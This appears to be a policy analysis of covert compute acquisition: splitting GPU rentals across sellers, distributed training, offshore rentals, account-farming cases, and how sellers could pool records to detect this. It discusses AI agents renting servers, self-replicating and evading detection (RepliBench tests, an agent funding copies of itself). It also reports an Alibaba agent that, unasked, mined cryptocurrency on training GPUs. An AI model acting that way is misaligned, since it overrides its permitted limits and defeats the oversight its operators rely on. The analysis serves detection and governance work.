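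The 94.5% in the table leaves out some waste. Anyone could join the run, so the organizers had to check each group's work and keep spare groups in case others left. On average, 24 groups submitted updates each round, but only 17 of those updates went into the model. A buyer who controlled all the machines wouldn't need to check for cheats and could probably manage with fewer spares.

Covenant-72B was decent for its size. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text. It did worse than LLaMA-2 on some other tests. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) says people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but calls it "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

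Training a model with more operations doesn't guarantee that it will perform better. Consilience 40B used about 2.9 × 10^23 operations, nearly five times as many as INTELLECT-1, but the version that Lidin and colleagues tested scored lower than INTELLECT-1 on all seven of their tests. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Consilience's developer, Nous Research, called it the largest distributed training run ever and announced that the company would now train several new models and concentrate on quality.

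0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, claims the record for a 2025 model with 107 billion parameters. The claim is based on a short experiment in *DiLoCoX*, in which Qi and colleagues trained the model for 4,000 steps on 160 GPUs, using software to slow the connections between them to 1 gigabit a second. They processed 3,728 tokens a second, and at that speed Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion tokens would take more than nine years. The widely quoted 357-fold speedup is relative to exchanging full updates at every step over the same slow connections, which nobody would do in practice. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, was 4.20, compared with 3.90 for ordinary training. This means that the model gave the correct next token about 26% less probability on average, though *DiLoCoX* treats the difference in loss as negligible. 0G Labs has since begun to retrain the model in public.

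All of these runs are small next to the largest ones in data centers. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest internet runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier runs, such as the one for xAI's Grok 4. Training Covenant-72B took about 1/200 of the old US reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. Even Marin, an open research model whose training began in September 2026, should need about five times as many operations as Covenant-72B. Marin uses 23 billion of its parameters for each token and will train on 18 trillion tokens, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026).

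The gap between internet training runs and frontier training has been closing. Epoch AI found that the largest internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. At those rates, they would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will do so this decade, because the projects would have to attract an enormous number of machines. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have done about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days.

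A buyer can pay for GPUs instead of relying on volunteers, but still has to find enough GPUs without attracting attention. If a buyer could collect at most about 2,000 H100s this way, those chips could do roughly 7 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, before any losses from scattering. That would be 14 times the compute of Covenant-72B, but only 7% of the 10^26 threshold.

### Whether anyone would split a training run

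*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) argues that low-communication methods make it "significantly more feasible" to avoid regulation by running parts of a training job at several cloud providers at once, though the paper is unsure how likely anyone is to try this. In its example, a training step takes 4 seconds and exchanging data over the internet takes 60. The GPUs compute only 6.25% of the time if they exchange data after every step, but over 97% of the time if they do so every 500 steps.

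Some researchers distinguish decentralized training, in which a community contributes machines without central control, from distributed training, in which one organization coordinates several sites. A buyer who splits purchases would be doing distributed training. This is easier in some ways than what the Covenant-72B team did, because the buyer could choose similar machines for every site and wouldn't have to deal with strangers. Big AI companies already train models across several data centers, but they can use dedicated fiber. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how such a run could use 10 gigawatts of power at a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. That is limited evidence about training on small servers with ordinary internet connections.

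Memory is a problem for a buyer who rents only 8 GPUs from each seller. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to hold the weights, the optimizer's records and other data. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs more than 1,000 gigabytes, but eight H100s have only 640. The Covenant-72B groups used B200s, which have more than twice as much memory as H100s, and still had to move some data off the GPUs during each round.

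Avraham and colleagues avoided the memory limit by dividing Pluralis-8B into seven stages and putting one stage on each machine. Text has to pass through all seven stages, so the machines communicate constantly. The team compressed this traffic about a hundredfold and set the minimum connection speed at 200 megabits a second.

Mixed hardware and failures seem more manageable. In ordinary training, every chip waits for the slowest, and a single failure can stop the run. In smaller tests, Avraham and colleagues' system tolerated tenfold differences between machines. During the main run, machines left 607 times, about once every 95 minutes, and training continued. Data centers have failures too. Meta's 16,384-GPU run for Llama 3 was unexpectedly interrupted about every three hours.

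Douillard and colleagues let each group of chips continue without waiting for the others, while a central program merges the updates that are ready. In a simulation with frequent failures among 1.2 million chips, the method kept the chips doing useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training that can drop failed chips. It also worked with two generations of Google's chips, but only after the team added a short grace period for slower groups, which raised the average score on image tests from about 26 to 37.

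Splitting a run also exposes the model to theft. With data parallelism, every site has a full copy of the weights, so a buyer with 64 sellers has given 64 companies or their employees a chance to steal them. Dividing the model into stages helps, because no site holds all of it. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) goes further by proposing a way to train and run a model together without any participant being able to assemble the full weights. The risk of theft matters a lot to a company with a valuable new model, but hardly at all to a buyer who intends to publish the weights.

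For most buyers, the drawbacks of scattering probably outweigh the benefits. If scattering raises the compute needed by a factor of 2.25, a training run that costs $1 million on 512 GPUs in one place would cost about $2.3 million split across 64 sellers. It would also take more engineering, and the regular updates would create traffic that sellers might notice. Someone determined to stay under a legal threshold might accept these drawbacks, but a buyer of this size usually has no threshold to avoid.

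### Moving a training run from seller to seller

A buyer can also start training at one seller, save the partly trained model and continue at another. Seferis and Fist consider this the simplest and cheapest way to divide a run, because the training itself hardly changes. The saved weights and optimizer state for the 70-billion-parameter model come to roughly 1,000 gigabytes. Transferring them at 1 gigabit a second would take a little over two hours, which is a trivial delay if it happens once a month.

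This is slow because only one seller's GPUs are working at any time. Training the model on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, takes about 5.9 × 10^23 operations. With 64 H100s at a time, the buyer could finish in about nine months, spending a month at each of nine sellers. With 8 at a time, it would take nearly six years, even if they had enough memory. Seferis and Fist assume that developers won't accept training runs much longer than 18 months, because a model that takes several years to train will be out of date when finished.

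Moving a run from seller to seller therefore hides how long it lasts, but not how many GPUs it needs at once. The growing buyer in the opening example wants 512 GPUs at the same time, so moving the run doesn't help.

### Running many copies

Copies of a finished model can work on different tasks without exchanging weights. Each site has to download the 140 gigabytes of weights once, which takes 19 minutes over a 1-gigabit connection, and after that it mostly sends and receives text. A server producing 5,000 tokens a second, at about 4 bytes each, would send 160 kilobits a second, or about one six-thousandth of the connection's capacity.

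Two H100s have just enough memory for the weights, so an 8-GPU server could comfortably run two copies of the model on four GPUs each. With one server from each of 64 sellers, the buyer could run 128 copies and do almost as much work as with 512 GPUs in one building. The buyer would lose a little efficiency because a large operator can move requests to idle machines more easily, but much less than it would by scattering a training run. Research experiments that each fit on one server are also easy to scatter.

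This makes running copies the most important case for an expanding agent. An agent that handles customer requests, searches for software bugs or trades on many markets can start another copy whenever it finds another 8 GPUs. Copies that need to cooperate can send each other instructions and results as text. Extra copies won't speed up a task in which every step depends on the one before, or make the underlying model smarter. But an agent with plenty of separate tasks could use 64 small accounts about as well as one large account.

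Some training can also run on scattered chips. Developers often improve a finished model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor the better ones. Kryś and colleagues point out that the machines making the attempts only have to return text and scores, so they can use ordinary internet connections. These machines need new weights from time to time, but Epoch AI notes that they can keep working with a version a few updates old.

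In 2025, Prime Intellect used scattered machines to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines took part, and those generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the weights. With the same division of work, a buyer with 512 GPUs would need only about 100 of them in one place, to update the weights. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they couldn't tell whether using scattered machines was the cause.

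A model's size limits how small the pieces can be. At 2 bytes per parameter, Marin's 535 billion parameters would take up 1,070 gigabytes, too much for eight H100s. Storing each parameter in 1 byte would make them fit, with some loss of precision. Cheaper hardware can sometimes work too. Kryś and colleagues give the example of an Apple M3 Ultra computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, which can run the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1.

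To copy itself to rented GPUs, an agent also needs its model's weights. It can download them if the model is open, like DeepSeek-R1. If the developer keeps the weights private, somebody would have to steal them first. Otherwise the agent would have to buy more use of the model from the developer or a cloud company that offers it, and that seller could see the account's usage grow.

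## Recorded cases of divided or concealed acquisition

Splitting has little downside for a buyer who only wants to run copies of a model, so it wouldn't be surprising if somebody had already done it. Many cases of hidden or disguised buying are public, but in most of them the buyer hid its identity and still bought in bulk. The cases that look most like smurfing involve free cloud accounts and subscriptions to AI models, not GPU rentals.

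### Chinese companies renting chips abroad

The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. But Chinese companies could legally rent the same chips from data centers in other countries until November 2026, when a new rule began to require licenses for large overseas rentals. Jacobs describes in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* how the two companies trained models in Singapore and Malaysia on chips owned by non-Chinese operators.

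The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that these rentals provide nearly a quarter of China's computing power and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian article on the institute's October 2026 study, puts the rentals at the equivalent of 1 million H100s out of 4.6 million this year, or about 22%, rising to 2.8 million out of 8.8 million by the end of 2027.

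Other estimates differ a lot, probably because cloud companies rarely publish their customers' names. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* put the rented share at about a fifth in November, after estimating more than a third in April with an older model. King (2026) calculated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that even a modest share of US cloud capacity could be adding more than 60% to China's compute.

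The leases that have become public are very large. Tencent's deal with Oracle, for example, covered about 100,000 chips over five years and was worth an estimated $7 billion. Oracle has since canceled it because US officials objected, according to a Financial Times report that Reuters could not confirm (Reuters, *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure*, 2026). The chips were in several data centers, but Oracle ran them all and knew the total.

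Moonshot, a Chinese AI startup, has discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Europe to run its models, according to Tom's Hardware. Each cluster would be at least a thousand times the size of the 8-GPU account in the opening example. ByteDance and Alibaba disclosed the scale of their plans to the US government when they asked for permission to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centers in Southeast Asia, ChinaTalk reports. The Commerce Department returned the applications without acting on them.

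The rented chips also seem to be concentrated in a few places. Three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. DayOne, which runs the two largest, gets 69% of its revenue from one technology company with a popular short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks that company is ByteDance. The 94% figure probably overstates the concentration, because researchers who track big data centers won't find 8-GPU rentals at small ones.

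In a smaller case in 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Sending the data over the internet could have taken months. The engineers had rented about 300 servers, or some 2,400 GPUs if each server had 8, and planned to fly home with the finished model. Carrying the drives kept the data off the internet, but one company still rented all of the servers to a single customer.

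Outsiders learned about these arrangements from people who knew about the deals and talked to journalists, and from the White House, which said publicly that Moonshot had used Blackwell chips at a site in Thailand. They did not pool any sellers' records. In the biggest cases, the seller had always known who its customer was.

Much less is known about Chinese companies renting compute inside the US. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), another think tank, thinks they probably do but prefer other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home. If so, fear of being noticed has influenced where these companies rent, but there is no sign yet that it has made them split up their rentals.

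### Front companies and smuggled chips

Other buyers have allegedly used intermediaries to conceal their identities. The US Commerce and Justice departments have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, which has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. It was also once due to rent 68.4 megawatts of data-center capacity in Malaysia, enough to power nearly 50,000 H100s at about 1.4 kilowatts each. ChinaTalk treats Megaspeed as an example of how computing power reaches Chinese firms through companies that look harmless.

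If the suspicions are correct, Megaspeed did almost the opposite of splitting. A front company can combine the demand of several hidden customers into one very large account. Its suppliers can see the total but don't know whom the company is buying for. Pooling the suppliers' records wouldn't help much, because they don't identify the beneficial owner or the final user.

*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research nonprofit C4ADS, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace restricted chips to China. The routes included purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. The report also mapped the ownership of a company that had imported $4.6 billion of chips. The same approach would work less well for rentals, because using a chip remotely doesn't create a customs record.

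Investigators also miss a lot, even when physical goods have to cross a border. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). Indictments and investigative journalism account for nearly 300,000. If the middle estimate is right, more than half of the smuggled compute doesn't appear in any public case.

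One smuggling network replaced the Nvidia labels on its chips with those of an invented brand, according to 80,000 Hours. It moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips. A seller's count of rented GPU-hours would not have revealed the relabeling.

### Free accounts for mining cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency miners have done something much closer to smurfing. Some cloud companies give new customers a small amount of free computing time, and miners have registered huge numbers of accounts to collect it.

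In October 2022, the security company Sysdig described one such operation, which it called PurpleUrchin. The miners had more than 30 accounts at GitHub, 2,000 at Heroku and 900 at Buddy, three companies that let programmers build or run software on their machines. In January 2023, Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that the same group had created more than 130,000 accounts on various cloud services. At its busiest, in November 2022, the group opened three to five GitHub accounts a minute.

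In this case the miners did divide their use of compute, both among accounts at one company and among different companies. Sysdig first noticed the operation when it examined software packages that the miners had put in a public library. Unit 42 then collected more than 250 gigabytes of the group's packages and used them to reconstruct how the operation worked. The packages connected accounts at companies that had no particular reason to compare their customers. This suggests that a divided buyer can be found, but these miners were easier to find because anyone could download their software.

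The free accounts offered ordinary processors, which would have been of little use for running a large AI model. They were good enough for mining, where each machine can work alone and needs hardly any data.

The miners also had a financial motive for opening many accounts, which a paying GPU renter lacks. Sysdig estimated that mining one Monero coin this way, then worth about $150, would cost the cloud companies more than $100,000, so the mining could be profitable only if the miners avoided nearly all of that cost. The group left bills unpaid on some accounts, though the largest that Unit 42 found was $190. A buyer who pays for 8 GPUs at each of 64 sellers saves nothing by opening more accounts and may lose a bulk discount.

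### Copying AI models through many accounts

AI companies have found similar behavior among customers who pay for a model's answers. A developer can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation and can take millions of questions. The companies that own the strongest models limit how much each account can use and forbid customers to train competing models on the answers. Some also refuse to serve companies in China. A developer who wants to copy a model therefore has good reasons to use many accounts under other names.

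In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which could easily pass for normal use. One network that resold access ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy Claude with unrelated customers' requests.

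Anthropic linked the accounts through their internet addresses, technical details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek also shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. Any one of these clues could have an innocent explanation, since thousands of people may share an office's internet address or use the same reseller, but it would be much harder to explain why thousands of accounts also asked for the same kind of training material.

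Later reports describe heavier use. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic says Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. At the average number of messages per account from February, that would take about 225,000 accounts, though Alibaba could have used far fewer if each was busier. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Anthropic announced in September it had disrupted further attempts by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. OpenAI linked part of another attempt to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that distillation was behind the improvements in its Kimi K3 model.

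These accusations were made by companies against their competitors, and the accusers haven't published the account records. But their description of how the copying worked is plausible and specific, and Anthropic and OpenAI could each directly see the activity on their own services. The accusations are probably the best evidence that well-funded AI developers are willing to divide purchases on a large scale when a seller limits what one account can do.

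The accounts were much easier to link than purchases from separate sellers would have been, because Anthropic held the payment details, internet addresses and questions for all 24,000. If the same developers had opened one account at each of 24,000 sellers, no seller could have compared the accounts. A GPU seller would also have less to compare, because it doesn't normally look at what its customers are running.

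### What AI agents have managed in tests

An AI agent that wanted to split its purchases would first have to be able to rent a server by itself. In April 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, which tested this as part of assessing whether a model could copy itself across the internet without human help. The institute divided the problem into obtaining the model's weights, starting copies on new machines, acquiring money or compute, and keeping access to the machines. It wrote 86 tasks in 20 groups and published detailed results for five leading models.

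The models worked in an isolated environment, with simulated cloud companies and payment services where possible. They were good at navigating a cloud company's website, choosing a server of the right size and sending cryptocurrency. For each group of tasks, the institute calculated the chance that a model would succeed at least once in ten attempts. The best model's chance was above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups, and in 9 groups when the institute counted only the hardest versions of the tasks.

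Identity checks were a bigger obstacle. Every model failed a task that involved fooling a simple KYC system with a made-up identity card and a matching photograph, and some tried to draw the card from basic shapes. The models also had trouble starting working copies of themselves and keeping them running. The institute expected the identity results to improve substantially because better image generators had come out after the tests.

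The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gave two models success rates above 60% on its self-replication tests, compared with about 5% for the best models of 2023. Models have become much more capable since then, so the failures of early 2025 are no reason to think that an identity check would stop an agent today. A check that only requires a picture of a document is probably the weakest. Contacting a bank or a company register would test whether the customer exists.

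RepliBench tested the parts separately, so success on every part would not prove that a model could combine them against real companies. The tests also don't measure how well an agent could keep a growing number of rentals hidden, which would take different skills, such as managing many accounts for months without making a mistake that connects them.

### Agents that pay for their own compute

An agent can avoid the banking system if a seller accepts stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose issuers try to keep them at a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Many compute sellers offer prepaid credits and deduct from them as jobs run. With x402, a payment standard that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched in May 2025, software can buy these credits without a person entering card details.

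Suppose an agent asks a seller for $20 of credit. The seller's server replies with a payment request giving the price, the accepted currency and an address. The agent's wallet software signs an authorization to transfer $20 in stablecoins, and the agent repeats its request with the signature attached. The seller, or a payment company working for it, checks the signature and the balance, makes the transfer on a blockchain and adds the credit to the account. The agent's software can repeat this whenever its credit falls below some level.

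At October's transaction price, $20 rents one H100 for a little over seven hours. Renting 512 would cost about $1 million a month, so an agent would need a large income or an owner willing to fund it.

Some agents already pay for their own compute. In February 2026, the company Conway Research released Automaton, free software that gives an agent a wallet and lets it pay for servers and model use with stablecoins. The agent has to earn money to keep running, and if it earns enough, it can start a copy of itself and fund the copy's wallet. Anyone can try the software, and it makes buying compute fairly easy. But the agent is doing what its creator set it up to do, so these purchases are not evidence of concealment.

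An incident at Alibaba is closer to what people worry about, although the agent didn't buy anything. In a technical report on their ROME model, published in December 2025, the company's researchers described an agent that, without being asked, opened a connection to an outside computer during training and used some of the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. The researchers found out after Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised alarms and they matched the alarm times with logs of the agent's actions.

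They could do this because the agent was using Alibaba's own machines, and the company kept both sets of records. If an agent had instead rented GPUs elsewhere with its own wallet, Alibaba's firewall might have recorded a little traffic to an outside seller, and the seller would have seen a customer who paid in advance.

### How common splitting is

No public case shows an AI agent spreading its rentals across sellers to hide its growth. There doesn't seem to be a well-documented case of an AI developer doing this with GPU rentals either.

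The lack of publicly known cases is weak evidence that buyers don't split purchases this way, because a buyer who did it well would leave almost nothing for the public to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone puts the chance that a buyer has already done this at 20%, and the chance that the public would have heard about it if so at 5%. Hearing nothing should then lower the first estimate from 20% to about 19%.

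Buyers' motives are a better reason to think that splitting has been rare. In both well-documented cases, a seller limited what each account could have. The miners wanted more free computing time than one account offered, and the developers copying Claude wanted more answers than Anthropic would knowingly sell them. A GPU seller normally sets no such limit and is happy to sell a customer more. The Chinese companies that rented abroad also wanted thousands of chips with fast connections between them, which they could legally get from one seller. Splitting would have given them a worse product and no legal advantage.

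That could change now that the US requires licenses for overseas rentals above a certain size. One analyst told the Hindustan Times that middlemen may be able to lease computing power for Chinese companies in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan, and ChinaTalk asks whether those companies will turn to data centers in Virginia. In both cases, companies would begin by changing the location or name, but placing smaller orders would be a natural next step for work that can run in pieces. Training a leading model is hard to break up this way, so splitting is more likely to appear first among companies that need GPUs to serve users.

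## Detecting a buyer whose purchases are spread out

If a company or an agent did split its GPU rentals, the most direct way to find it would be to add up the sellers' records. Let x_i be the number of GPUs that seller i rents to the buyer. The buyer's total across all sellers is

X = Σ x_i

At the end of the year in the opening example, there are 64 sellers and every x_i is 8, so X is 512. Suppose each seller has an alarm that goes off when a customer doubles its use within two months. None of the 64 alarms ever goes off, but the same alarm applied to X would go off after two months.

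The pooled view will usually be incomplete, because some sellers won't share their records. If the sellers that share account for a fraction c of the buyer's total purchases, X, the pooled view shows cX. With c = 0.6 and X = 512 GPUs (both invented figures), that is about 307 GPUs.

Incomplete records can still show that a buyer is growing. If c stays near 0.6, the pooled total doubles every two months, as the true total does. But c is a share of this buyer's purchases, not of the market, so the buyer can change it by choosing where to shop. If a buyer rented its first 32 GPUs from sellers who share records and the next 480 from sellers who don't, it would seem to have stopped growing after four months.

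Adding up a buyer's purchases also requires knowing which accounts belong to that buyer. If the sellers connect only 70% of the 307 GPUs to this buyer, the visible total drops to about 215. If the buyer split the purchases equally among four company names and nobody connects them, the 307 GPUs appear to belong to four customers with about 77 each.

The total also needs a common unit, because an H100 is as fast as seven to nine older gaming cards. Heim and colleagues propose "compute accounting", which in its simplest form multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the hours of use and an assumed level of efficiency. Eight H100s running for 30 days could do about 8 × 10^21 useful operations, which is an upper limit on how much computation the customer did with them.

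### Linking accounts to one buyer

Purchases are easy to add up when a company makes them all under one registered name. If a buyer uses different names, sellers have to rely on clues such as card numbers, internet addresses, device identifiers and login times. Customers can fake many of these. Heim and colleagues list linking cloud accounts to real people and companies as a problem that still needs work.

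Better identity checks would help, but the best-known proposal isn't meant for small customers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) calls for a compute threshold that captures high-risk frontier developers and burdens others as little as possible.

Linking accounts to the same buyer is hard partly because there are so many possible pairs. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If 50 buyers have 64 accounts each, about 100,000 of those pairs have the same owner, so the odds for a pair picked at random are about 1 to 5 million. If a shared internet address is 1,000 times as common among pairs with the same owner as among unrelated pairs, finding one improves the odds only to 1 to 5,000. A second independent clue of the same strength improves them to 1 to 5, and a third to 200 to 1. In practice, the clues often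 aren't independent, because one shared office can account for several of them.

Sellers can group accounts that are linked only indirectly. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares a device with C, all three belong in one group. Suppose any two of the buyer's 64 accounts have a 5% chance of sharing a strong clue. With records from every seller, each account would link to about three others on average, and the largest connected group would typically contain about 61 of the 64. With records from only 38 sellers, the largest group would contain about 29 of the 38 accounts, or about 230 GPUs. Each additional seller that shares its records also makes the other sellers' records easier to connect.

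This calculation treats clues as random, which overstates the sellers' chances of detecting a careful buyer. Such a buyer may leave no strong clues at all, though a careless one may use the same card everywhere. Following chains of clues also spreads mistakes, because one wrong link can merge two honest companies, and everyone connected to either of them, into a single customer that seems to have suddenly grown.

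*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) avoids the linking problem by assuming that one actor may be coordinating all of a cloud's customers. This assumption makes sense for an inspector who doesn't trust the country or company running the cloud, but a GPU seller that made it would have to suspect all of its customers.

### The problem of false alarms

Suppose sellers screen 1,000,000 customers, of whom 50 are splitting their purchases. The screen flags 90% of the splitters (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity). It will flag 45 splitters and about 10,000 honest customers, so only about one alarm in 223 is correct. If each alarm takes an hour to check, checking them all will take one person about five years of full-time work.

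A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, about 40 splitters and 100 honest customers remain flagged, so more than a quarter of the alarms are correct. But an honest customer who looked suspicious the first time is likely to look suspicious again for the same reason. A fast-growing startup that uses several clouds, for example, could easily fail both checks. If the second check clears only 90% of the honest customers the first one flagged, 1,000 false alarms remain and about one alarm in 26 is correct.

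The second check should therefore use a different kind of evidence. Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers what they intend to do with the hardware, comparing the answers with automatic measurements, and following up where the results are unclear. A seller could also ask a flagged customer to name its other suppliers and state its total purchases. If the total matches the pooled records, the customer probably isn't hiding anything.

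Sellers could also ignore customers whose pooled totals are small. Suppose only 2,000 of the million customers have pooled totals above 250 GPUs, including 45 of the splitters. The first screen would then flag about 40 splitters and only 20 honest customers among these 2,000. This is a large improvement, but it only works if the accounts are linked first. Otherwise, the buyer in the opening example appears as 64 separate totals of 8 GPUs, and the size filter removes all of them.

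### Seferis and Fist's method

Seferis and Fist propose a detailed procedure for finding developers who split up the training of a frontier model. They start from five assumptions, which fit a big training run much better than they fit small rentals.

| Assumption | Seferis and Fist's reasoning | Fit for a buyer with 8 GPUs at each of 64 sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten cloud providers can train a frontier model | The equipment is specialized and very expensive | Poor: dozens of companies rent out single servers |
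| Providers can record key measurements of each job without seeing private data | They already collect most of them for billing and maintenance | Good for chips and hours, less certain for other measurements |
| Providers can establish who their customers are | They already keep names, addresses, card details and device identifiers | Poor: these details may identify only an account |
| Providers may report large jobs and their owners to each other or to a regulator | A few providers could easily exchange data they already have, although governments would have to cooperate | Poor: none of the jobs is large |
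| Developers want to finish training within about 18 months | A model that takes much longer will be out of date | Irrelevant if the buyer is running finished models |

Because of the last assumption, Seferis and Fist consider the method a success even if secret training remains possible, as long as it would take a developer three years or more.

The first of their two algorithms sorts jobs into "training", "potentially training" and "non-training". If a customer declares that a job is training, the algorithm accepts this. Otherwise it compares three measurements with thresholds:

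- C, the total number of operations
- R, the throughput, or operations per second
- B, the speed of the connections between servers

The algorithm classifies a job as training if it reaches all three thresholds, potentially training if it reaches one or two, and non-training if it reaches none. Seferis and Fist suggest setting C at 10^24 operations if the law requires developers to report training runs above 10^26. This margin means the algorithm can catch one piece of a run split into as many as 100 pieces.

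They argue that disguising a job can't defeat this test, because a customer can add fake activity but can't remove the operations that training needs. This argument is convincing for C and R but weaker for B, since low-communication training sends much less data between servers. A large job would still reach the other two thresholds.

The second algorithm takes all of one customer's potential training jobs, at every provider, and looks for combinations that could form a single run:

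1. It adds up jobs that run one after another.
2. It adds up jobs that run at the same time, but only if they exchange more than a set amount of data, D.
3. It adds up combinations of both.

The algorithm marks the customer for inspection if any combination reaches the throughput threshold R or the legal threshold of 10^26 operations. Seferis and Fist want R to be low enough that a developer who stays below it would need at least three or four years to train a frontier model. A threshold of 10^18 operations a second would be low enough, because reaching 10^26 operations at that speed takes just over three years. About 2,500 H100s would reach that threshold if each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

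### A worked example

Suppose a developer runs one job at each of three clouds, and each job uses 1,000 H100s for 100 days. At 4 × 10^17 operations a second, each job performs about 3.5 × 10^24 operations. The first algorithm marks all three as potential training because each exceeds 10^24 operations.

| How the three jobs run | Combined operations | Combined operations per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
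| At the same time, exchanging more data than D | 1.04 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^18 | Inspection |
| At the same time, exchanging less data than D | Not added together | Not added together | No alarm |
| One after another | 1.04 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^17 | No alarm |

In the first row, throughput triggers the inspection, although the total is only about a tenth of 10^26. In the second row, the algorithm is right unless the jobs are parts of one training run that needs very little communication. The third row is not a failure by Seferis and Fist's standard, because a developer who continued at that pace would need nearly eight years to reach 10^26.

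For the buyer with 8 H100s at each of 64 sellers, each server does about 3.2 × 10^15 operations a second, or 0.3% of R, and has no fast connections to other servers. It would take almost ten years to reach 10^24 operations. Unless the buyer declares that it is training a model, the first algorithm marks all 64 jobs as non-training, and the second never adds them up.

Adding them wouldn't be enough either, because 512 H100s reach only about a fifth of R. If the sellers lowered the thresholds enough for the method to catch this buyer, every rental of an 8-GPU server would count as potential training, and every customer with about 500 H100s would face an inspection.

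### How far the method's promise holds

Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is "probably both feasible and practical to implement". They reason from assumptions and don't test the algorithms on providers' records or run a trial. Their reasoning is fairly persuasive for a frontier training run divided among a few big cloud providers that share reports, because the developer would need thousands of chips from each provider, which the providers would almost certainly notice.

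Even in that case, the method assumes that someone has already done the hardest step, which is working out that the customers at three different clouds are the same developer. The second algorithm starts with a customer ID and all the jobs that belong to it. If the developer buys through three unconnected companies, the algorithm will run once for each company and find nothing to combine.

The algorithm examines every subset of a customer's jobs, and 64 jobs have more than 10^19 subsets, so a practical version would need a shortcut. Seferis and Fist prefer false alarms to missed training runs, and they think extra inspections would be affordable because few companies can pay for frontier training. That argument fails if the thresholds are low enough to cover thousands of smaller companies.

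Heim and colleagues give another reason to think that splitting a frontier run would be difficult. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times the compute of the last one. If the reporting threshold is just above the compute used for the current generation, a developer would have to divide the next model's training among more than ten providers to keep each share below it, and there may not be that many with enough chips.

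That argument depends on frontier models continuing to exceed the threshold. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. Many used far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report. A developer training such a model doesn't need to split the run to avoid a 10^26 threshold, so an algorithm that looks for this kind of evasion won't detect the developer.

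Deciding which operations should count is also getting harder. When the EU drafted its AI Act, the first stage of training used 90–99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning and for generating training data, and the rules often leave this out. Much of that work involves running a model many times, so Seferis and Fist's method could miss it if it is done in small, separate jobs.

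Seferis and Fist concede that the method would fail if developers could train a frontier model with almost no data passing between sites, for example by training its parts independently and combining them at the end. Researchers had tried this only on a small scale, but if it worked for frontier models, the algorithm would have no basis for adding the jobs together. Seferis and Fist also note that removing the safety training from an open model takes very little compute, so looking for large training runs won't reveal it.

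### Telling training from other work

Many proposals for monitoring compute rely on workload classification, which uses measurements to infer what kind of job a customer is running. Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud companies in 2023 and 2024 and found that the companies often already collected suitable measurements, such as how busy the chips were and how servers communicated. In one earlier experiment, a classifier told apart AI jobs of ten different designs with 95% accuracy.

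Heim and colleagues doubt that this result would carry over to a real cloud. The researchers ran most of the jobs themselves on a small range of hardware, and real customers' software and data vary much more. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator, since it would produce 50,000 false reports among a million honest customers.

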